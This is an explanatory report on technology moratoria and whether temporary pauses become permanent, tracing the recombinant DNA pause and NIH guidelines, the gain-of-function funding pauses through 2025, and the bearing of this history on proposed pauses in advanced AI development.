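# Technology moratoria and whether temporary pauses become permanent

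## What a technology moratorium is and the ways it can end

A technology moratorium is a halt to some kind of research, development or use that the people who declare it describe as temporary. Scientists have declared moratoria on their own experiments, legislatures have written them into statutes, and groups of states have agreed on them at treaty conferences. Moratoria have covered gene splicing, nuclear tests, commercial whaling and mining in Antarctica. The word goes back to Roman law, in which an imperial edict could allow a debtor to defer payment, and it still implies that the halted activity will resume, though it may not. Some moratoria have lasted months, and others have remained in place decades after the date set for their review.

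Scholars have written little about moratoria as a class. One of the few comparisons comes from the debate over whether to suspend climate engineering (deliberate intervention in the climate to limit warming). Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, examined twelve cases from diplomacy and biomedical science to see what such a suspension could achieve. They place a moratorium midway between consent and prohibition. They argue that anyone designing one must settle its scope, who adopts it and must obey it, and the conditions for ending it. The conditions for ending it cause most of the difficulty.

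### Terms

- A moratorium is a halt to an activity that its authors announce as temporary, whether they act voluntarily or by law. In 1974 molecular biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until someone had assessed the hazards.
- A ban is a prohibition with no stated end. The London Convention of 1972 prohibits the dumping of high-level radioactive waste at sea.
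- A de facto halt is a stop in practice where no rule forbids the activity. From 1999 twelve member states of the European Union, enough to block any approval, held up licences for new genetically modified crops, although the law still provided for licensing them.
- A funding pause is a government's suspension of its own money for a kind of research, which leaves privately funded work legal. In the late 1980s a US health official stopped federal money for transplants of fetal tissue until a panel had answered ten questions about them, as Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, recounts.
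- A sunset clause is a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The negotiators of a 1994 trade treaty suspended one disputed type of legal complaint for five years.
- An exit condition is what somebody must show or do before a moratorium lifts. The International Whaling Commission, when it voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, tied its reassessment to a scientific report on sustainable catches, due in 1990.

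Official labels are a poor guide to which of these a policy is. The European Union has maintained that it never had a moratorium on modified crops, only a prudent process of assessment. It is also common to call a measure a moratorium when it isn't one. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to consider guidance against climate engineering, with small-scale research exempt. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* points out that people now often call this non-binding invitation a moratorium. And some people who impose a "temporary" moratorium never mean to lift it. Cook-Deegan, writing in 1997 for the US commission then considering human cloning, described this use of the word as “a ban I don’t want to call a ban”. His example was the limits Congress had put on federal money for fetal and embryo research,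 which were temporary only because they were part of temporary funding laws.

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. A risk-management moratorium allows time to assess a hazard and devise controls, so at least some results would satisfy its supporters. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think the activity is wrong in itself, and a safety study is unlikely to change their minds. A bargaining moratorium stops the parties to a negotiation from taking what they are negotiating over. Nearly half of the twelve cases mix these purposes, so some supporters of a moratorium may be waiting for it to end while others hope it is permanent.

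A moratorium can be written to end on a set date, after an outside event (Herzog and Parson's example is a rise of more than 2.5°C in global average temperature), through a procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting, or by some mixture of these. A date is clear, but it may arrive before anyone has learned anything. A substantive condition is tied to what people care about, but someone has to judge whether it has been met.

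In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a non-governmental body, proposed a moratorium on large-scale solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Its conditions for ending the moratorium were enough research to support an informed decision and an adequate governance framework, but it defined neither. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defended the vagueness, arguing that nobody can codify the required knowledge and institutions in advance. Just Security warned that even people who all want good governance would disagree about what counts as adequate, so a moratorium could last far longer than its proposers expected. Both points seem right. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* notes that conditions can be so onerous or so undefined that nobody can meet them in practice, in which case the moratorium works as a ban.

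### Endings, and failures to end

The simplest ending is expiry, when the term runs out and nobody renews it. Clear examples are uncommon. In 2000 the United States and Mexico agreed to ban drilling for ten years within 1.4 nautical miles of a new sea boundary in the Gulf of Mexico, and they later extended the term to 2014. The moratorium ended then because the two countries had signed a second treaty on how to develop the shared oil and gas, which completed the negotiations it was meant to protect.

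A moratorium can also be replaced by graded rules, which allow an activity under safeguards that rise with its estimated risk. The molecular biologists of 1974 replaced most of their halt with such rules within a year. Authorities may also let the activity resume after a review. In 1974 Congress barred most research on living fetuses until a new national commission had made recommendations. The commission, which had four months, advised allowing most of the research under conditions.

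Repeal tends to be slower and more political. Congress imposed another moratorium on fetal research in 1985, repeated it in 1988, and removed it in 1993 after the newly elected president, Bill Clinton, urged it to. The government had changed by then, but Cook-Deegan does not describe anyone meeting an exit condition.

Some moratoria collapse because a party breaks them or an outsider ignores them. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom suspended nuclear tests in 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. Tension between Washington and Moscow rose, and France, which had made no such promise, carried out its first test. The talks stalled, and the moratoria collapsed in 1961. But a breach ends a moratorium only if others follow. France broke off a later moratorium of its own in 1995 and soon reinstated it after international protests.

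Some moratoria do not end. Members of the World Trade Organization have kept two in place by repeatedly renewing them. The first, a five-year suspension in the 1994 treaty on intellectual property, covers complaints against a state that has broken no rule but has deprived another of a benefit it expected from the treaty. Members were still extending it in December 2015, and Herzog and Parson report that they did so without substantive discussion. The second is a 1998 promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. IISD's *Online Tariffs?* recounts that members made the promise while they studied the new online trade, then renewed it at one biennial conference after another. Neither moratorium restrains research, but they show how little it takes to stop a sunset clause from taking effect when renewal is easier than settling the dispute.

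Conversion occurs when a ban replaces a temporary halt. A clear example is the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea, which the 1972 convention had left legal. The parties adopted a voluntary moratorium in 1983, pending an expert assessment due in 1985. The assessment reached no conclusion about the risks, so they extended the moratorium indefinitely and asked a second panel to report by 1993. That panel found no evidence of significant harm, but the parties banned the practice in 1993, with five abstentions and no votes against. The scientific findings had very little influence on the decision. Public pressure had by then turned most governments against dumping, and both sides could quote the panel's reports in their favour.

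A moratorium can also continue without a renewal or a ban because its supporters never accept that the exit condition has been met. The whaling moratorium took effect in 1986. In 1990 the commission's scientists reported that hunters could take some stocks sustainably under quotas. The member states declined to lift the moratorium until they had new procedures to make sure that whalers kept to the quotas, and talks on those procedures stalled. Just Security describes the result as a de facto ban. Although the restriction has lasted, it has not been fully effective. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, and Japan went on catching whales under an exception for research.

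### Measuring duration and permanence

Measuring how long a moratorium lasted requires knowing its start, its stated term and its actual end, and each can be hard to determine. The whaling halt began in 1982 if counted from the vote, or in 1986 if counted from when it took legal effect. The gap is wider for American fetal research. The riskier projects needed approval from a federal ethics board that ceased to exist in 1980, which produced a de facto halt five years before Congress legislated. The halt lasted thirteen years until the 1993 repeal if counted from the end of the board, or eight if counted from the statute.

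A moratorium may be set to last for a fixed period or until a particular event, or it may have no stated end. Governments sometimes change from one kind of term to another while the moratorium is in force. In 1992 Congress approved a one-year moratorium on American nuclear tests, which President Clinton then extended until a comprehensive test-ban treaty entered into force. That treaty needs ratification by forty-four named states, and several have not ratified it, so the one-year moratorium was in its twenty-fourth year when Herzog and Parson wrote in 2016. We know only the minimum length of a moratorium that is still in force, and an average that leaves out such cases will make moratoria look shorter than they are.

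"Permanent" also needs a workable meaning short of "forever", since no human rule is known to last that long. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog survey of technologies that societies delayed or gave up, Matthijs Maas mentions a firearms ban under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns that ended after 250 years. The 1993 ban on dumping radioactive waste is subject to review every 25 years.

A temporary restriction can be considered permanent for practical purposes if it is still in force more than ten years past its stated term or has no end in sight. The whaling halt meets the first criterion because by 2016 it had run twenty-six years past its 1990 review. The halt on mining in Antarctica does not, because the states that agreed to it in 1991 set its term at fifty years. The second criterion is for moratoria with no stated term, and it takes more judgement. It can reasonably be read to mean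 that no end date is set, no one can say what would satisfy the exit condition, and no process that might lift the restriction is making progress. The ten-year cut-off is a convention, and a different one would change how a few cases are classified.

The test is based only on outcomes, which do not always match intentions. Cook-Deegan thought Congress clearly meant its limits on fetal research to be permanent, but the 1985 moratorium ended after eight years.

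### Why the question matters for AI

Several people have proposed a pause in the development of advanced AI, and what they should want from it depends on what they fear. Some mainly fear extinction or a loss of human control over AI systems. They would worry most about a pause that ends too soon, because a sunset date arrives or a rival defects, and work resumes with the safety problem unsolved. A pause that became a permanent ban would trouble them much less. Maas argues on Verfassungsblog that the less likely one thinks it is that anyone can align advanced AI (make it act in accordance with human values), the stronger the case for giving it up permanently.

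Others share that fear but also think it would be a catastrophe never to gain the benefits of advanced AI, so they have to worry about a pause that never ends. Maas observes that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, were among the first to warn about AI but have generally held that humanity should build it eventually. Safe systems could bring enormous scientific and economic gains and might help people survive other global dangers, and on some moral views the systems' own interests would count as well. For people who think this way, delaying AI a few years for safety research may be a small loss, but a permanent pause would give up most of what it was meant to protect. Two people can therefore sign the same call for a pause and still disagree sharply about its exit condition, because one wants it to be hard to meet and the other wants to be sure that someone can meet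 it.

### Barnett's two types

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who argued against an indefinite pause on AI, made a simple claim about the historical record. Moratoria on technologies, he wrote, broadly seem to come in two types: those that governments or scientists quickly lift, and those that lawmakers later codify as indefinite bans. He put three cases in the first group:

- the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research of 1974
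- the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities such as easier spread between mammals
- a partial moratorium on genetic screening by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2013

His second group includes the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a 1963 treaty later codified, and various countries' moratoria on human cloning and on editing the human germline (changes to DNA that children inherit). He thought it unclear whether anyone would ever lift these bans, unless they became impossible to enforce.

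Barnett offered this as a broad impression based on a handful of examples, not a survey, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. It implies that few moratoria should last many years and then end, and that the ones that endure should do so because someone wrote them into law as bans. One of his own examples fits this pattern imperfectly, since the nuclear powers had resumed testing two years before they signed the treaty.

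## Pauses replaced by graded safety rules: recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another, often to a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. They put the combined DNA into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece each time it divides. The 1974 moratorium on part of this work is the standard example of a short scientific pause. It formally ended after seven months, although the rules that replaced it prohibited some of the same experiments for years.

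### From the first warning to Asilomar

The worry about recombinant DNA began with the work of Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who was building recombinant molecules with genes from the tumour virus SV40. A colleague, Robert Pollack, feared that such molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives both in laboratories and in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Berg had no plan to put them into bacteria, but held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe. His decision didn't bind other researchers, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a plasmid with antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, where the genes worked.

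In June 1973 scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. In a letter quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, the session's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote that the new hybrid molecules “may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public”. The academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. By then other researchers were asking for plasmids, some to do the tumour-virus experiment he had given up. Time's *Doomsday* reports that this shocked him, and that when the committee met in April 1974 its members promptly agreed to ask everyone to stop.

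Their letter came out on 26 July 1974, thirteen and a half months after the Gordon Conference. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that their strain did not already have, or combinations of resistance that do not occur in nature.
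- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The committee asked researchers to weigh carefully any plans for a third kind of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, because animal DNA often contains sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. It did not ask them to stop this work. The letter was much narrower than the common description of it, a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, suggests.

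The committee had little data and admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It asked for the deferral to last until either the hazards had been better evaluated or adequate methods existed to stop the molecules from spreading. It also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee to oversee hazard research and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. NIH created the advisory committee ten weeks later, on 7 October. Many scientists protested against the pause, but the National Library of Medicine describes it as universally observed.

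The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, seven months after the letter, with about 150 participants. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, conceded that evaluating the hazards had “proved to be extremely difficult”. The participants still agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should proceed behind suitable barriers. They ended the moratorium under the second half of its exit condition, because they had a plan for containment, and left the first half, evaluating the hazards, for later.

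The plan was to match containment to estimated risk on a four-step scale, with rules that started strict and changed as knowledge improved. Three kinds of experiment would still have to wait: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. Many experiments with animal viruses could go ahead only in bacteria shown to grow poorly outside a laboratory. Such strains were still in development, so a wait for them replaced the moratorium on some Type 2 experiments.

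### How the graded rules worked

NIH's advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar closed. NIH director Donald Fredrickson released the finished guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar and twenty-three months after the letter. NIH (1976) noted in its announcement that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions. The rules bound NIH's own laboratories and the institutions it funded. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies chose to comply.

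Every permitted experiment had to meet two requirements, one of which was a level of physical containment from P1 to P4. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes these levels from inside the agency. P1 was the ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 required air to flow inward through the whole laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in air-tight cabinets, behind further barriers such as airlocks and showers.

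The other requirement was biological containment, which meant using a host that would probably die if it escaped. The lowest level, EK1, used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. For EK2, geneticists had to weaken K-12 until only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. They could make it dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature or sensitive to sunlight and bile. EK3 required the same weakness, confirmed by tests in animals.

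Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that the two kinds of barrier were meant to work together, so that one would hold if the other failed. The combination depended on the source and nature of the foreign DNA. By January 1977, NIH had certified one weakened strain with either of two plasmids, along with one modified virus for carrying DNA into bacteria. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, so experiments that needed one were allowed in principle but could not be done.

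Six classes of experiment remained forbidden:

- recombinants with DNA from dangerous pathogens, such as smallpox or Lassa virus, or from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk
- the deliberate cloning of genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin and snake venoms
- recombinants likely to make a plant disease more virulent or let it attack more species
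- the deliberate release into the environment of any organism containing recombinant DNA
- the transfer of drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally, where this could undermine a drug's use in medicine or farming
- work with more than ten litres of culture where the recombinant DNA made a harmful product, unless the committee granted an exception

This list includes many of the letter's Type 1 experiments. The voluntary deferral of those experiments had become compulsory, at least for researchers with NIH funding.

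### The evidence and the loosening

NIH had promised to review the guidelines at least once a year and to relax them only on substantial evidence. The first important evidence came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. According to Talbot, the experts there reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Although this consensus concerned only one strain, about 80 per cent of all recombinant studies used it, as Johnson (1982) reported to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. The US Environmental Protection Agency later used the Falmouth proceedings as a primary source for its own risk assessment of K-12 (EPA, 2015).

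NIH scientists also tested a more specific fear, that a bacterium carrying a virus's DNA could infect an animal with the virus. They chose polyoma, a tumour virus of mice. As a baseline, they measured how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at starting an infection. The average infective dose by injection was still only 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms. Mice that swallowed micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

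In the main experiments, the team put polyoma DNA into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that ate the live bacteria did not become infected. Some mice became infected when the researchers injected them with certain recombinants containing two linked copies of the viral DNA, and critics emphasized this result. Feeding is the better model of the accident people had worried about, in which a laboratory worker swallows some bacteria, so the results were reassuring about K-12 in the gut but less so about other hosts and other routes. They were published only in 1979, after the first major revision of the guidelines, so they are relevant mostly to later revisions.

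The third kind of evidence was experience. Talbot wrote that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. That is a good record, but researchers did much of the work under containment, so it can't fully show whether the organisms were harmless or just well confined.

The first major revision took effect on 22 December 1978. NIH had mailed its proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. The new version generally lowered the required containment and exempted the least hazardous experiments. Under its amendment procedure, anyone could propose a change. NIH would publish the proposal at least thirty days before a committee meeting, and the committee would debate it in public and advise the official who decided. NIH then amended the rules about every three months. Most of the dates below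 come from Johnson, and the intervals are calculated from them.

| Date | Step | Time since previous step | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 1973 | Gordon Conference | – | – |
| 26 July 1974 | Berg committee's letter | 13½ months | – |
| 24 February 1975 | Asilomar meeting opens | 7 months | 7 months |
| 23 June 1976 | NIH guidelines | 16 months | 23 months |
| 22 December 1978 | First major revision | 30 months | 4 years 5 months |
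| 29 January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 work | 13 months | 5 years 6 months |
| 1 July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 research | 17 months | 6 years 11 months |
| 21 April 1982 | Simplified guidelines | 10 months | 7 years 9 months |

Some members of the advisory committee thought this was too fast. In December 1979 a Harvard microbiologist on the committee urged Fredrickson to reconsider a K-12 exemption that his colleagues had voted for. He wrote that weakened strains had survived in people better than predicted, and that nobody had tested whether they passed genes to the anaerobic bacteria that dominate the gut. He also complained that each exemption created pressure for another.

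In April 1981 the committee considered a proposal to go much further and turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. One of its two sponsors was David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter. The committee debated several versions. Its own draft of December 1981 would have dropped the outright prohibitions, which were still in force more than seven years after the letter, and only warned against cloning toxin genes and new drug resistance. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version by Susan Gottesman that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments.

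### The Cambridge moratorium

Scientists had imposed the 1974 pause on themselves, but in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a review board studied the matter. The lower-risk P1 and P2 work could continue.

The board's seven members were a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a community worker, a hospital nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted their report in February, about seven months after voting for the pause.

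The Cambridge case is some evidence that a pause can end quickly even when the people who want to do the work don't control it. The Cambridge board had no stake in the experiments and could have recommended a ban. But it had a short deadline, a single question to answer, and a finished set of rules to borrow, since NIH had released its guidelines only weeks before the council acted. Princeton, Amherst, Berkeley and several other towns later made the same guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland.

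### Why Congress passed nothing

Companies without federal money could ignore the guidelines. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to find ways to extend them to everyone. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law, and members of Congress introduced sixteen bills. The proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete.

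Two bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber. More than a hundred witnesses had appeared at the hearings, and Talbot attributes the failure to great disagreement over the bills' provisions. The scientific case for a law was also weakening as Congress debated it. The Senate committee reported S. 1217 in July 1977, a month after Falmouth, but the bill had been shelved by the end of October. That same month Berg opposed one of the House bills, saying that the evidence no longer supported his original fears. Many biologists now thought a law would be burdensome and unnecessary because the guidelines already handled the problem.

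It's hard to say how much each of these mattered. Voluntary compliance by industry must have made the gap seem less urgent, and a much milder 1980 bill, which would only have required companies to notify the government of their work, also failed. The lack of legislation affected how long the restrictions lasted, because the rules stayed in administrative guidelines that NIH could loosen without asking Congress to repeal anything.

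### Why the pause ended quickly

Matthew Barnett counts this moratorium among those that were quickly lifted. "Replaced" would be more accurate than "lifted", because federally funded American researchers worked under tighter rules after June 1976 than before the letter. The halt did end quickly, though, for several possible reasons.

The pause's narrow scope surely helped, because most molecular biologists could keep working and gave up little by observing it. Scope explains their compliance better than it explains why the pause ended, since a narrow pause might just as easily persist when fewer people have a reason to fight it.

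So few laboratories worked on recombinant DNA that their researchers could nearly have fit into one conference centre. NIH funded the vast majority of the American projects, so it could enforce its rules by withholding money, as it later did in the gain-of-function pauses. In *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, Fountain (2026) offers this part of the story to AI companies that are each afraid to slow down alone.

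Testing of the hazards cannot explain why the scientists at Asilomar ended the moratorium, because they still knew very little about the risk. The Falmouth workshop took place more than two years later, and the polyoma results came after that. Testing does explain why NIH could relax the rules and why the relaxation convinced most experts.

Commercial interest also came mostly afterwards. In 1975 Berg and colleagues wrote that the techniques had no practical application yet. Over the next few years bacteria produced human insulin and growth hormone, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent engineered organisms. By then companies were bringing proposals to the NIH committee, and the Harvard critic of 1979 thought their pressure was distorting its decisions. Money may well have sped up the loosening of the rules, but in 1975 the stronger motive was probably scientific,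 because the researchers badly wanted to do the experiments.

The most important factor seems to be how the pause was designed to end. The people who called it intended to resume, and their letter named the body that would write the rules and the meeting that would review the question. They also chose a condition that better containment could satisfy even if the hazards remained uncertain. If they had accepted only proof of safety, the participants at Asilomar could not have met the condition, and the halt might have lasted at least until Falmouth.

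### What Asilomar left out

The same design has drawn lasting criticism. Berg and colleagues dealt with accidental harm to laboratory workers, the public, animals and plants. They did not discuss the technique's use in weapons, or whether people should alter living things this way at all. The public also had little say. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes that public interest groups took no part. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025), an essay for the fiftieth anniversary, describes a gathering made up mostly of American scientists, with some company and government representatives and sixteen journalists.

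In June 1982, the NIH committee declined to add a prohibition on biological weapons to the guidelines because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered recombinant DNA. That was reasonable as a matter of law, but the convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was secretly running a large weapons programme at the time. The organisers of an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 put biological weapons on the agenda, which suggests that they did not want to repeat the omission.

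The reply to the objection about public consent is that consent came later but was real. Reporters covered the meeting from inside. Almost no one on the Cambridge board had scientific standing in the dispute. From 1978, at least six of the 25 voting members of NIH's committee had to come from fields such as law, ethics or public health, and every local biosafety committee needed two members from outside its institution. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, went further and credited the conference with opening a new era in the public discussion of science policy. Still, the public joined the debate after the scientists had decided to resume the research, and mostly discussed the conditions.

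Berg was not always sure about what he had started. Distillations magazine quotes him as saying in March 1977, during the fight over legislation, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do." He added that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it again. He later suggested that the early caution may have contributed greatly to the technology's success, but in 2008 he doubted that a conference like Asilomar could happen again. The narrow agenda that critics object to probably helped Asilomar succeed, since 150 people could agree in four days on how to contain a bacterium but would probably not have agreed on the ethics of altering life.

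## Funding pauses lifted by official review: gain-of-function research

By 1982 NIH had relaxed most of its rules on recombinant DNA, and molecular biologists worked for almost thirty years without another halt like the one in 1974. Since 2012 there have been three such halts, all over gain-of-function research. The U.S. Government (2014) defined this as any modification of a biological agent that gives it new or enhanced activity. That definition covers much ordinary laboratory work, but the dispute is about the small share of experiments that could make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease.

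When it announced the second of the three pauses, the U.S. Government (2014) said that gain-of-function studies help scientists judge which agents could start a pandemic, and that they help with preparing for one and developing countermeasures. It also acknowledged the risk that a modified germ will escape by accident or that someone will misuse it.

| Pause | Imposed by | Covered | Meant to last | Lasted |
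|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | Influenza researchers, voluntarily | Experiments on the spread of H5N1 bird flu between mammals | 60 days | About a year |
| 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017 | US government | Federal money for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Until a new federal policy, expected in 2015 | 3 years 2 months |
| From 5 May 2025 | US president | Federally funded work that makes any disease agent or toxin more dangerous | Until agencies implement a new policy, which was due in 120 days | Over 18 months by late November 2026, and continuing |

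### The voluntary pause of 2012

H5N1 influenza has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011, news emerged that two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* traces the first pause to this result.

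On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced in a joint letter that they would stop experiments of this kind for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and other scientists discuss the risks. They proposed an international forum but, unlike the molecular biologists of 1974, they set an end date without saying what had to be decided before the experiments could resume. When the 60 days ended, the discussion had barely started, so they continued the pause.

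The researchers ended their pause with a second letter in January 2013, after about six times the announced term. They argued that many governments had had time to review the question, and that researchers in countries that had settled their rules could resume. Those in the United States, or working elsewhere with American money, were to wait until the US government had settled its own rules. A month later, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, issued a special funding review for H5N1 proposals.

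### The funding pause of 2014

The second pause followed several biosafety incidents at federal research facilities, which NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cited as the reason to reassess the risks. The best known was a possible exposure of government laboratory staff to live anthrax, which had nothing to do with gain-of-function experiments. But if federal laboratories could mishandle anthrax, they could also mishandle an influenza strain that researchers had made more contagious.

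According to HHS, the government stopped releasing money for studies that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more able to spread among mammals in respiratory droplets. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials could ask privately funded researchers to stop too, but could not require them to.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, the pause would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. As in 1974, new rules were enough to end the pause, but this time the officials who had imposed it could adopt the rules themselves. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that they expected to finish the new policy in 2015.

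The pause at first stopped 21 projects. Agencies could exempt work they judged urgently necessary for public health or national security. Over the three years, NIH exempted ten of the projects, five on influenza and five on MERS, so the pause ended early for nearly half of the 21. Many of the MERS researchers had been trying to develop an animal model for testing treatments, which few people had meant to stop.

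For the main review, the government relied on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, and on public meetings held by the National Academies. NIH also commissioned a risk-benefit study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The firm mostly compared modified strains with natural ones, because data on laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate absolute probabilities. It found that most kinds of gain-of-function experiments added little to the danger of the natural viruses, but that a few could create a strain with greater potential to cause a pandemic.

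In May 2016, the advisory board similarly concluded that only a small subset of the research was worrying enough to need extra oversight. It advised that experts from several fields review such proposals before anyone funded them. It also thought that some experiments should not take place because their risks outweighed any benefit.

The board took nineteen months to give its advice, and the government took another nineteen to turn that advice into a working policy, a period that included a change of president. The White House issued guidance in January 2017 on what a review should contain, but HHS did not adopt its own version until December. Half of the pause therefore came after the experts had answered the main question. Such delays are easy to overlook when a pause begins, because people are thinking about how long the science will take.

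### How the 2017 framework worked

HHS published its review framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, citing the framework as its reason in NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The framework applied to any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", which BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) glosses as an enhanced pathogen that is likely to be both highly transmissible and virulent. A proposal went through these steps:

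1. Scientific reviewers assessed its merit, as they would for any grant.
2. If NIH wanted to fund it, NIH staff judged whether the work could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. If so, they referred it to HHS.
3. A committee at HHS, with members from fields such as biosafety, security, law and ethics, examined the proposal against eight criteria. Among other things, the applicants had to show that no safer method would answer the same question, that their institution could do the work safely, and that the likely benefits justified the risks.
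4. The committee recommended funding the project, funding it with changes or conditions, or refusing it.
5. NIH made the final decision and supervised any project it funded.

The 2017 rules were graded rules of a sort, but they depended on a judgement about each project, and NIH made the first judgement itself. Under the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines, by contrast, a biologist could look up an experiment and find the containment it required. The 2017 framework did not cover work on vaccines or on the surveillance of natural strains.

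Few projects ever reached the committee. In the framework's first four years HHS reviewed three.

CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre that reports on infectious disease, interviewed experts at the time, and most welcomed the decision. Its article *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* also recorded some doubts, including about how researchers could responsibly publish their findings. Some scientists told CIDRAP that they planned to resume their experiments. WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* said the move “may mark the end of a long saga”.

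### The halt of 2025

Covid-19 reopened the question, as some people believed the virus came from a laboratory, perhaps after researchers had altered it, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals. In 2023 the advisory board said the 2017 definition was too narrow, and in 2024 the government wrote a broader policy to replace it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, that policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it.

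On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that stopped it. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. He told agencies to end or suspend their funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

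NIH issued its instructions on 18 June. The University of Maine's notice to staff quotes a definition that covers research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, if the work makes it more harmful or more transmissible. NIH would terminate support for such projects if foreign institutions ran them in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all others "at least until implementation" of the new policy. Institutions had until 30 June to review all their federally funded work (Elliott, 2025).

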